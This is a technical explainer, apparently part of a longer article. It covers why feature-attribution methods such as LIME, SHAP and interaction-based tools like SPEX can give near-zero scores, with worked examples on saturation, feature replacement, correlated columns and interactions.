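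A probability can also stay near zero. By default, LIME explains the class numbered 1 for text and tables, whichever class the model chose. A classifier with 20 topics might give a message a probability of 0.98 for topic 7 and 0.0001 for topic 1. If topic 1 remains just as unlikely for the altered copies, every feature's score for topic 1 is correctly near zero, but the user wanted to know about topic 7. For models with more than two classes, a reply in the Spark issue recommends `top_labels=1`, which selects the most probable class.

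### Explaining the log-odds instead

When the features' effects add up on the log-odds scale, explaining the log-odds removes the saturation. In the example, the surrogate then fits perfectly and scores every feature 0.8 at every kernel width, apart from the negligible effect of the ridge penalty. Users of the tabular explainer can do this by choosing its regression mode and passing a function that returns one log-odds value per row.

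Common tools don't necessarily work this way. The text-explanation library ferret converts a model's raw scores to probabilities before passing them to LIME, so saturation affects its results too. Another library, ELI5, fits its surrogate with cross-entropy, a loss designed for probabilities, which puts the coefficients of a logistic surrogate on the log-odds scale. But because of a limitation in scikit-learn, ELI5 approximates each probability by making ten duplicates of an altered copy and dividing them between the classes. At a probability of 0.9997, only about one duplicate in 3,000 would belong to the other class, so the surrogate can learn little from copies near the input and has to rely on copies that have lost more of the evidence.

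The log-odds scale is harder to read. According to LIME's README, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, users can subtract a word's weight from the predicted probability to see what would happen without the word. That doesn't work for log-odds, because the same weight changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting probability. Removing a feature with a log-odds weight of 0.8 lowers a probability of 0.69 by 0.19, but it lowers a probability of 0.9997 by only 0.0004.

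It also magnifies differences that may have no practical importance. Raising a probability from 0.9999 to 0.999999 changes the log-odds by 4.6, about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.99. A feature could get a large score for making a nearly certain model slightly more certain.

For some models the log-odds can be infinite. If all 100 trees in a forest vote for the same class, the forest gives that class a probability of 1. The user then has to cap the probability below 1, and the choice of cap affects the scores. If removing a feature changes one vote, the probability falls to 0.99. The log-odds then falls by 2.3 with a cap of 0.999, and by 9.2 with a cap of 0.999999.

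With more than two classes, users also have to decide what the log-odds should compare. Neural networks usually produce one raw score per class, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A class's raw score can therefore rise without the class becoming more likely. Using the difference between two classes' scores avoids this problem, but it explains only why the model preferred one class to one other.

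### Models that are constant in patches

A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions and gives the same output throughout each one. A random forest averages many trees, so its output is also constant within regions, but the regions are smaller. The gradient is zero for every feature inside a region.

S-LIME draws its altered copies of the input close to the original, so when a model's output is flat near the input, it gives all zeros once its radius is small enough. Gaudel and colleagues call these weights mathematically consistent but useless, because their information is too local. They suggest a wider radius, or a surrogate made of rules instead of weights. In their tests on recordings of starlight, S-LIME became more faithful at small radii for every model except one built on a decision tree. At its best radius, it found 68% of the stretches of the recordings that this tree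 used, compared with 45% for LIME.

For example, suppose a tree outputs 1 for incomes above $40,000 and 0 otherwise, and the applicant earns $47,000. If the explainer draws copies evenly from within r of that income, without bins, the fitted slope is zero as long as r is at most $7,000. Beyond that it is

slope = 3(r² − 7,000²) / (4r³)

| Radius r | Slope per $10,000 of income |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0 |
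| $10,000 | 0.38 |
| $12,100 | 0.41 (the maximum) |
| $20,000 | 0.33 |
| $100,000 | 0.07 |

The zero at $5,000 is correct because no income change of that size alters the decision. It doesn't mean that income is irrelevant to the decision, since income is the only feature the tree uses.

Suppose a forest has 100 trees that each split on income at a different point, evenly spaced from $20,000 to $70,000. The output rises in steps of 0.01 every $500. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the steps, although an extra $10,000 raises the output by 0.20. A zero gradient describes the effect of a change much smaller than $500, which probably isn't what an applicant means by a small change.

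LIME's usual copies of a text seldom stay inside one patch, because deleting a word is a large change. For simple decision trees on text, Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME at its default settings gives large coefficients to the words that are pivotal for the prediction. So if default text LIME gives all zeros for a forest, the fact that the forest's output is constant within each patch is not enough to explain them. It explains zeros much better for methods that change numbers slightly.

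### Accuracy that needs no features

A model that always gives the same answer has a flat output everywhere. If 95% of cases are in one class and the model always predicts that class, it is right 95% of the time, so high accuracy is compatible with zero scores for every feature.

Three models classify 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill. Each model calls a patient ill if its output is above 0.5. The first gives every patient a 0.05 probability of being ill. The second gives a probability of 0.40 to 40 ill patients and 60 healthy ones, and 0.01 to everyone else. The third returns only hard labels, and it labels 40 ill patients and 40 healthy ones as ill.

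| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 95% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Informative, but never above 0.5 | 95% | 50% | 0.87 |
| Finds most of the ill patients | 95% | 88% | 0.88 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ill patients and the share of healthy patients that the model classifies correctly. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random ill patient gets a higher output than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half.

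Ordinary accuracy doesn't separate the three models. Balanced accuracy separates the third, the only useful classifier at this threshold, from the first two, but is the same for those two. The second model uses its features to separate patients at 0.40 from patients at 0.01, so at least some explanations of its probabilities should have clear scores. Explanations of its hard labels would all be zero, like those of the constant model. AUC differs between these two models because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

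Class imbalance can also produce correct near-zero scores for an accurate model. A fraud detector might output 0.001 for an ordinary purchase and for nearly every altered copy of it, because nothing about the purchase is suspicious. Its explanations for the frauds it catches should give some features scores well away from zero, whereas a constant model gets zeros for every input.

### Two questions about one prediction

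Whether zero is the right score depends on what the user wanted to know. They may have wanted to know how a small change to the input would affect the output, or what the prediction is based on, meaning which features account for the difference between this output and the output for some reference input. Gaudel and colleagues draw a similar distinction between LIME, which roughly approximates the rate of change at the input, and Shapley values, which divide up the difference from a reference. They regard the two methods as complementary.

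In the ten-feature example, removing any one feature changes the probability by 0.0004, so "almost nothing" is the right answer to the first question. For the second question, the probability is 0.49966 higher than for an input with none of the features, and the ten features contribute equally, so each has a Shapley value of about 0.05. LIME's coefficient of 0.025 at q = 0.5 matches neither answer. It is about 60 times the effect of removing one feature, and the ten coefficients add up to only about half of the total difference.

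The first question matters to someone who wants to know whether a small error in a form could have changed a decision. A zero is then useful and reassuring, provided the explainer's changes were as large as the errors the person has in mind. But a doctor who asks why a model gives a 99.97% probability that a tumour is malignant learns very little from being told that no single measurement would change the prediction. The doctor wants to know which evidence led to such a high probability, and a near-zero explanation doesn't show that.

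If a model is constant everywhere, zero is the right answer to both questions, since no reference input has a different output. For the other kinds of flatness, the answer to the second question depends on the reference. If the hard-label user's zeros were exact, "This ball is red and gold" had the same label as an empty text, so there was no difference between the two to attribute to its words. There would be a difference to attribute if the reference were a sentence that the model put in another class.

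## Does the answer depend on how a feature is removed?

The choice of reference matters even when an explainer removes only one feature. Most models need a value for every feature, so the explainer has to replace the one it removes. Depending on the replacement, the same feature of the same model can have a large score or a zero score.

### Four ways to fill the gap

| Method | What the model receives | Question the score answers |
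|---|---|---|
| Deletion | a shorter input | How does the output change if this part is absent? |
| Fixed reference value | a blank, a zero or an average | How does the output change if the feature has this particular value instead? |
| Independent draws | values from random rows of the data | How much does the model's output depend on this slot? |
| Likely draws | values that are plausible given the remaining features | How much does this value add to what the other features already imply? |

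An explainer can delete a feature only if the model accepts inputs of different lengths. Text classifiers do, and so do vision transformers, which treat an image as separate patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) contrasts them with convolutional networks, which need a complete grid of pixels. For a convolutional network, the explainer has to black out or blur the patch, and the replacement pixels can push the output toward certain classes.

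Replacing a feature with a fixed reference value gives a score of zero when the feature already has that value. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out patches of brain scans, and some of those patches were already black. Blacking out such a patch leaves the scan unchanged, so its score is zero for any model.

Replacing a feature with values drawn independently of the other features avoids relying on one chosen value, but it can produce implausible combinations, such as an adult's height with a baby's weight. Drawing values that are likely given the other features avoids such combinations but takes more computation, as *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) notes. It also requires first estimating which values are likely.

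### Two nearly identical columns

Suppose a table has two normally distributed columns, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The input has the value 2 in both columns. One model outputs the average of the two columns and another outputs only the first, so both output 2.

If the explainer replaces the first column with independent draws, which average 0, the averaging model's output falls from 2 to 1 on average, so the score is 1. A fixed reference value of 0 gives the same score. Likely draws average 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 because the second column still contains a 2, so the output averages 1.99 and the score is only 0.01.

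| Model and measure | Scores with independent draws | Scores with likely draws |
|---|---|---|
| Average of both columns, single removal | 1, 1 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| Average of both columns, Shapley value | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| First column only, single removal | 2, 0 | 0.02, 0 |
| First column only, Shapley value | 2, 0 | 1.01, 0.99 |

With likely draws, the single-removal scores for the second model are 0.02 and 0, although its output is the value in the first column. Shapley values aren't near zero, because they also include the cases in which the other column is missing, but they assign nearly half the credit to the second column, which the model doesn't use.

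Surrogate coefficients fall in between. For the averaging model with independent draws, each coefficient is 1 at any keep probability q. With likely draws, each is 0.01q + 1.99(1 − q), which is 1 at q = 0.5 and 0.21 at q = 0.9. These values are almost exactly twice the coefficients for the OR rule. Likely draws therefore make two columns look interchangeable even though the model adds them.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses a version of the averaging model in which the columns are identical. Each column is then statistically irrelevant, since it adds no information to the other, but the formula still depends on both. For example, it outputs 0 for the input (0, 0) and 1 for (2, 0). The paper also simulates data with three pairs of near-duplicate columns, all used in the formula, and twelve columns of noise. Retraining the model without one column at a time gave the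 near-duplicates low scores, comparable to those of the noise columns, whereas shuffling one column at a time gave both members of each pair high scores.

### When a language model puts the same word back

For text, a language model can supply likely replacements for a removed word. Kim and colleagues proposed one such method, Input Marginalization, in 2020. It hides one word and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, to predict possible replacements and their probabilities. It then averages the classifier's output over those replacements and compares the average with the original output.

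In *Double Trouble* (2021, revised 2022), Pham, Bui and colleagues compared Input Marginalization with simply deleting the word. In one example, the first sentence is about people preparing "hot air balloons" and the second is about people preparing cars. Readers consider "hot" and "air" important for judging that the sentences contradict each other. But when either word is hidden, BERT predicts it with high probability (0.9997 for "hot" and 0.9877 for "air"). Input Marginalization scored both words near zero, and the scores stayed near zero when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights three times.

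A short calculation explains this. Let p be the probability that BERT gives to the original word, f the classifier's original output, and f(other) its average output for the other candidates. The drop in probability is

f − [p·f + (1 − p)·f(other)] = (1 − p) × (f − f(other))

The factor 1 − p depends only on BERT and the sentence. For "hot" it is 0.0003, so the drop can't exceed 0.0003 for any classifier, even one designed to react only to that word. The score is near zero because BERT can predict "hot" from the rest of the sentence, so it doesn't show whether the classifier uses the word.

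BERT often restores the original word, and more often in longer texts:

| | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Long passages with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 20 | 24 | 299 |
| BERT's first guess is the original word | 49% | 59% | 65% |
| Average size of a score, with deletion | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Average size of a score, with BERT | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy lost when one word is deleted | 3.5 points | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
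| Accuracy lost on LIME's altered copies | 16.4 points | 25.7 points | 17.9 points |

When BERT's first guess for a removed word was correct, it gave that guess an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. Pham and colleagues conclude that the word's score can't exceed about 0.19. That limit applies to differences in probability, but they computed the scores from log-odds, which can differ by much more. For example, if BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.81 and every other candidate lowers the classifier's output from 0.999 to 0, the score is 7.9 on their base-2 log-odds scale. A near-zero score is therefore certain only when BERT gives the original word a probability close to 1.

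The randomisation test on all words supports this narrower conclusion. For film reviews, randomising the classifier's last layer reversed the sign of 62% of the scores with BERT and 71% with deletion. The scores with BERT were less sensitive to the classifier, but most still depended on it.

Kim and colleagues found that their method, Input Marginalization, did better than deletion-like alternatives, but their test, like the method, used BERT to replace words. Pham and colleagues reproduced that result, then found that plain deletion did better when the test deleted words instead. Retraining the classifier without the highest-scoring words, as in ROAR, also gave no evidence that Input Marginalization was better. Deletion did significantly better in one of six comparisons, and the other five showed no significant difference. In all three datasets, deletion's explanations also overlapped more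 with the words that people had highlighted.

Leaving the original word out of BERT's suggestions would prevent the automatic zero. But if that word has a probability of 0.9997, the other candidates are all implausible, and the point of using BERT was to avoid implausible text. Pham and colleagues suggest that replacing whole phrases may work better. BERT can't predict "hot" from "air balloons" if those words are hidden too.

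LIME already hides many words at once, about half of them on average in these experiments. Filling all the gaps with BERT's first guesses improved LIME's results in the retraining tests. After the top 30% of words were removed from the film reviews, the retrained classifier's accuracy was 70.8% with BERT's guesses and 77.5% without them (lower is better). Agreement with human highlights fell slightly, from 0.568 to 0.557 on a scale from 0 to 1.

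LIME's scores can also shrink when BERT restores hidden words, because LIME still records those words as missing. If the classifier is additive and BERT restores a word in 80% of the copies where it was hidden, the word's coefficient is a fifth of what it would be if BERT never restored it.

### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over tabular data began with a mismatch between theory and software. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the SHAP package in 2017, defined its Shapley values by drawing values for the removed features that are likely given the remaining features, but approximated them by drawing those values independently of the remaining features. Others then tried to improve the approximation.

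Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, objected that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They pointed out that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes those inputs in the world. To measure the effect of one input, an experimenter would set it by hand and leave the others at their usual values, which amounts to drawing the others independently of it. In their example, two binary columns are always equal and the model outputs the first. If missing values are instead drawn to be likely given the known ones, the unused second column receives half the credit.

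The opposing argument is that independent draws test the model on impossible inputs. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) list Aas and colleagues and Frye and colleagues among those who use likely draws. They list Sundararajan and Najmi, and Datta and colleagues, on Janzing's side. They think the choice depends on the purpose, and give two examples.

The first is a bank's loan model. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, in order, to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent draws. However, the test favors that ranking, because a linear model's Shapley value with independent draws is the amount the log-odds falls when the feature is set to its average. That amount is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its average.

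The second example is a search for genes that affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a model that tends to keep only one gene from each correlated group. Likely draws recovered more of the 40 genes than independent draws did, because they gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. But independent draws did about as well when used with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the calculations for likely draws took six hours.

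*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third method, in which the replacement values for removed features depend on the remaining features only if those features cause them. If two columns are correlated because of a common cause, such as a nurse's and a doctor's records of the same fever, this method gives the same Shapley values as independent draws. If one column causes the other, the Shapley value of the cause also includes its indirect effect through the other column.

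More recent work has not settled the question. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for likely draws, warns that independent draws are misleading when features are highly dependent. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that independent draws emphasise the model's algebra too much over the statistical structure. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls likely draws standard but acknowledges that their distribution is usually unknown and must be estimated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that estimating it makes the explanation rely on a second model, which may itself be unfaithful.

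*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) criticises both approaches because independent draws miss the effect that one feature has by changing another, while likely draws can reverse cause and effect. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the version that draws every feature separately produces the most unrealistic inputs, but analysts rated it highest for clarity, which is evidence about its readability rather than its accuracy.

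For a near-zero explanation of a particular model, Janzing and colleagues have the stronger case. A zero from likely draws may be due entirely to correlations in the data, as with the two columns above. Independent draws rule out that cause, but the model may then behave strangely on the altered inputs.

### What LIME does to correlated columns

LIME's code for tabular data samples each column independently. Gruber points out in *LIME and Sampling* that this discards all correlation between the columns, including among the removed ones. In the two-column example, both values lie in the same quarter of their ranges in about 88% of real rows but in only 25% of LIME's unweighted copies. One in eight copies combines a value from the top quarter of one column with one from the bottom quarter of the other, which practically never happens in the real data.

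These unlikely rows, such as the patients in the earlier example whose two fever records disagree, can reveal what the model uses. Independent draws break the redundancy between the columns, which likely draws would preserve. But they can't break redundancy in the model itself, when either column alone is enough for its prediction.

The disadvantage is that training does nothing to ensure sensible predictions on such rows. Gruber warns that many unrealistic copies close to the input could distort the surrogate even when its fit looks good. He did not encounter this problem in his own experiments, which he attributes to the models being well behaved where data are sparse. Large neural networks for images and text may be less well behaved there.

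### Unnatural images and text

Sridhar and colleagues show a vision transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out only patches that don't contain the tumour, the prediction changes to "healthy". They call this kind of shift missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class for intact and altered inputs.

Such a shift could produce a near-zero explanation. Suppose a model gives a scan with 16 patches a tumour probability of 0.98 if at most one patch is missing, and 0.02 otherwise. If LIME keeps each patch with probability 0.5, the model gives only 17 of the 65,536 possible copies a tumour probability of 0.98. Because the model classifies almost every altered scan as healthy, the expected score of every patch, including those with the tumour, is about 0.0004.

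Sridhar and colleagues tried using average colours for images, deletion for text and averages for tables, but none of these simple changes reliably removed the bias. None of them samples a realistic replacement, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would have helped. Built-in support for missing values doesn't reliably remove the bias either. For XGBoost, a popular tree-based model, it made the bias worse on two of the three tables.

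Their own method, MCal, corrects the model's output without changing the model or the replacements. It multiplies the model's class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each, choosing the matrix and constants so that altered inputs get the same class as the intact ones. With this correction, LIME and SHAP were better at finding patches of the brain scans that could preserve the prediction on their own. But the fitting also favours "tumour" for copies that have lost the tumour, so the correction could hide a real effect. The new feature scores also describe the corrected model, which may not be the one in use.

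In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) replaced the words LIME would delete from a text with words written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They made 20 altered copies of each text, leaving the unremoved words unchanged. In half of the copies, the new words were meant to preserve the classifier's label, and in the other half they were meant to change it. They found that language models tend to replace a word like "terrible" with "poor", which keeps the sentence fluent but also preserves its meaning. A near-synonym can cause the same false zero as a restored word, so they told the model not to use synonyms for important words when trying to change the label.

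They compared the scores with words that people had marked as important, using 50 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets. The measure is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would get 0.5:

| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with deletion | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe, free paraphrasing by a language model | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
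| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM did best on all three, but fluency may not be the main reason. LLiMe's paraphrases are also fluent, and they did worse than deletion on film reviews. BERT's fluent replacements didn't improve LIME's agreement with human highlights in Pham and colleagues' tests either. The larger difference may be that LIME-LLM is designed to substitute words that change the label and to focus on words expected to matter. Using those replacements addresses a fifth question, how the output changes when words are replaced with others of opposite meaning. It also lets the language model's estimate of which words matter influence the scores.

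The comparison may also understate LIME's performance. Mihaila and colleagues give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the default for text is 25. If they ran it at 0.75, the ridge penalty would shrink each coefficient by about 96% for a 20-word text, although the ranking of the coefficients could stay the same. Agreement with human readers can't show which words a classifier uses, because an accurate classifier may rely on words that no reader would mark.

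## Can scores for pairs and groups reveal jointly important features?

Scores for individual features can't show an effect that features have only in combination, whichever replacement an explainer uses. Some tools therefore also score pairs and larger groups. A pair's score can be large even when both features score zero individually, and its sign helps distinguish features that must be present together from features that can substitute for each other. The main obstacle to scoring groups is the number of possible groups.

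### A score for a pair

The interaction of two features is

I = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

where 1 means that a copy keeps the feature and 0 that it lacks it. This is the effect of adding feature 1 when feature 2 is present, f(1,1) − f(0,1), minus the effect of adding it when feature 2 is missing, f(1,0) − f(0,0). If the features' effects simply add up, the two are equal and the interaction is zero.

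For the three two-feature rules from the first section, it comes to:

| Rule | Calculation | Interaction | Surrogate coefficient of each feature, q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| OR | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both equal | 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 | +2 | 0 |

AND and OR have the same coefficients, but their interaction scores have opposite signs. A positive score means a feature adds more when its partner is present, and a negative score means it adds less. "Both equal" has coefficients of zero and an interaction score of +2, the highest possible for outputs between 0 and 1.

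With more than two features, the interaction of features i and j can depend on which other features the copy keeps. If T is the set of those others, then

Δ(T) = f(T ∪ {i,j}) − f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T ∪ {j}) + f(T)

The Shapley interaction index averages Δ(T) over all sets T of the same size, then averages the results over sizes 0 to n − 2. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every T equally, which corresponds to a keep probability of q = 1/2. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition that covers both indices for groups of any size. For a larger group, Δ adds the outputs for subsets missing an even number of the group's members and subtracts the outputs for the other subsets.

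Pair scores help less when many features can replace one another. In the review with ten words of praise, any one of which is enough, the interaction between two of the words is −1 if the other eight are missing and 0 otherwise. The Shapley index for each pair is −1/9, which is still noticeable, but the Banzhaf index is −1/256. Someone who got near-zero scores from LIME at q = 1/2 would get near-zero Banzhaf scores for pairs too.

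### Groups that pairs miss

Under three-way parity, the output is 1 if an even number of the three features are missing, and 0 otherwise. When the third feature is present, the interaction of the other two is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. When it is missing, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. These two values average to zero, as they do for every pair, although changing any one feature always changes the output. The score for all three features together is 4.

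| Parity over | Surrogate coefficient, q = 1/2 | Shapley value | Pair score, Banzhaf | Pair score, Shapley | Score for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 features | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 8 |

The Shapley values for the three features must add up to the difference between the output with all the features (1) and with none (0), so they aren't all zero. But they don't show that the model computes parity, because a model that adds 1/3 for each feature has the same values.

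Drawing copies closer to the input helps with pair scores, as it did with single-feature scores. If a copy keeps the third feature with probability 0.9, the average pair score for three-way parity is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6.

The sign is also harder to interpret for larger groups. A group of three features scores +1 if the model needs all three, but it also scores 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = +1 if any one of them is enough. The pair scores still distinguish the two cases, because each pair's Shapley index is +0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second.

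### The number of groups

A model with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ possible groups.

| Features | Pairs | Groups of exactly five | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 15,504 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 75 million | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 8 × 10¹² | about 10³⁰¹ |

Measuring each pair of words in a 200-word text once, with all the other words in place, takes about 20,000 model outputs, as many as a quadratic surrogate has coefficients. An interaction index needs more, because it also has to average over which of the other words are present.

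If a tool scored every group of features by its Δ with all other features missing, the output for any copy would exactly equal the sum of the scores of all groups whose features are present in that copy, including the empty group. Scoring every group is feasible with 20 features, but with 200 a tool has to decide which groups to leave out.

### Faith-Shap and SHAP-IQ

One solution is to score only groups up to a chosen size. *Faith-Shap* (2022) does this by fitting a polynomial to the model's outputs, with one term for each allowed group. The polynomial is a local surrogate with extra terms. The fit gives the most weight to copies of the input with almost none or almost all of their features removed, and the polynomial must match the model's outputs exactly for the full and the empty input.

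The paper proves that only one index fitted in this way satisfies four conditions. First, the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the two models' scores. Second, features that play the same role get equal scores. Third, a feature that always adds the same amount to the output, whichever other features are present, gets interaction scores of zero. Fourth, all the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty input. If groups are limited to one feature, the scores are ordinary Shapley values.

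A feature's own Faith-Shap score depends on the largest group allowed in the surrogate polynomial. For "both equal", each feature scores 0 when the polynomial has no pair term. Adding a pair term makes the polynomial match the rule exactly, and each feature then scores −1 and the pair scores 2. A feature that scores zero may therefore get a nonzero score once the surrogate includes a term for the interaction. Pair terms don't help with three-way parity, where each feature scores 1/3 and each pair scores 0.

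In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) list three versions of a Shapley interaction index, each based on different conditions, and call the choice of a unique one an open question. Their method estimates all three with the same sampling procedure. It reuses each model output in the score of every group, adding or subtracting it depending on how many of the group's features are missing from that copy of the input. They also provide guarantees on the quality of the approximation and estimate each score's variance.

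The error can be large because the variance grows with the square of the output's size, as Thies and colleagues point out. Suppose a model outputs 0.99 for every copy, so the true interaction of every pair is zero. With 1,000 copies drawn at q = 1/2, the plain version of this estimator has a typical error of 4 × 0.99/√1,000, or about 0.13, for the Banzhaf index. Subtracting the average output first removes the error in this case. Without that step, a user who turns to pair scores because LIME's scores were all zero could easily mistake noise for interactions.

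### SPEX

Another solution is to assume that only a few groups matter and search for those. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. In its opening example, "Her acting never fails to impress", single-feature methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, although each word is negative on its own. SPEX instead scores the pair.

SPEX writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one per group. Let w be 1 for a feature that the copy keeps and −1 for a feature that it lacks. The three two-feature rules become:

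AND = 1/4 + w₁/4 + w₂/4 + w₁w₂/4

OR = 3/4 + w₁/4 + w₂/4 − w₁w₂/4

Both equal = 1/2 + w₁w₂/2

These are Fourier expansions, and the numbers multiplying the terms are Fourier coefficients. LIME's coefficient for feature 1 at q = 1/2 is twice the Fourier coefficient of w₁, and the Banzhaf interaction of features 1 and 2 is four times the Fourier coefficient of w₁w₂. The expansion of parity over any number of features has only a constant and one other term, so parity is an easy case for a method that looks for a few large coefficients.

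To find those coefficients without trying every group, SPEX chooses its altered copies systematically. Imagine eight switches, each wired to a random half of the features. Flipping a switch removes the wired features that are present and restores those that are missing. The switches' 256 possible settings give 256 copies. SPEX calculates 256 sums from the outputs for these copies, and each group's coefficient falls into exactly one sum. If only a few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain just one large coefficient.

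SPEX then has to work out which group that coefficient belongs to. It repeats the 256 copies with the same set of features flipped in every copy. The coefficient changes sign if the set includes an odd number of the group's members and otherwise stays the same. After many repetitions, using a different set each time, the pattern of sign changes identifies the group. The sets come from an error-correcting code, of the kind that protects digital messages from noise, so SPEX can identify the group even if a few signs are wrong. With Kang and colleagues' setting, the basic decoder is certain to succeed if the group's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

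SPEX does this with three independent wirings of the switches. When it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums for the other wirings, which may leave only one large coefficient in a sum that had two. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing new.

For a text of 93 to 215 words, each set of copies has 41 versions, so SPEX needs 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model outputs, about six times LIME's default for text. For about 1,000 words, SPEX needs 43,008, so the number of outputs grows slowly with length.

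Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a small language model that classifies film reviews and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered questions from two collections, HotpotQA and DROP. For the questions, the output was a measure of how likely the model was to repeat its original answer. They calculated R² on 10,000 new random copies per text:

| Texts | Number of features | LIME | All single features and pairs | SPEX |
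|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.63 | too many to fit | 0.82 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | too many to fit | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
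| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.43 | too many to fit | 0.48 |

Interactions matter, most of all for the short HotpotQA texts, where the answer depends on combining facts from several sentences. Where there are few enough pairs to fit, they account for much of the gain, and for one group of texts they did slightly better than SPEX. But LIME's average R² isn't close to zero in any row. For these models, joint effects explain part of what a linear surrogate misses, but they don't account for a complete absence of single-feature scores.

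The signs also made sense in an example that paired a photograph with the caption "A dog playing with a basketball". Patches showing the dog interacted positively with patches showing the ball, while different parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other, as expected if they carry the same evidence.

In another example, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, which makes not pulling the lever the right answer. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was right only 11.8% of the time, and SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, which mentions that the reader hasn't stretched. Removing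 that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%. This removal test is better evidence than a plausible score because it tests the group of words directly.

SPEX can fail if many groups matter, as with the ten words of praise. The Fourier form of "at least one of ten" has 1,023 coefficients besides the constant, all of size 1/1,024, so none stands out. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses a form better suited to redundant evidence. It splits the output into AND terms, which count only if every member of a group is present, and OR terms, which count if at least one is. The ten words then need only one OR term. The paper reports that 50 to 150 terms are usually enough to reproduce a language model's outputs for one input.

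### ProxySPEX

Producing tens of thousands of outputs takes a lot of compute when the model is large. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by also assuming that important groups contain smaller important groups. They tested this assumption on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, running SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9. They took each group with one of the largest coefficients, left out one member at a time, and checked whether the remaining group's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases. Nearly all of these groups could also be built up from a single important feature by adding one feature at a time, with every group along the way also important.

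If an important group contains a feature with a large coefficient of its own, LIME at q = 1/2 gives that feature a clearly nonzero score. LIME's scores would vanish for groups like parity, whose members have no separate effects, but such groups seem to be rare in these two models. The evidence covers only 40 inputs. It also doesn't rule out zeros caused by saturation, because for the reviews Butler and colleagues explained a raw score instead of a probability.

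ProxySPEX draws random copies at q = 1/2 and fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs. Boosting sums many trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Trees suit this kind of structure because they split on one important feature first and then on others that matter within each branch.

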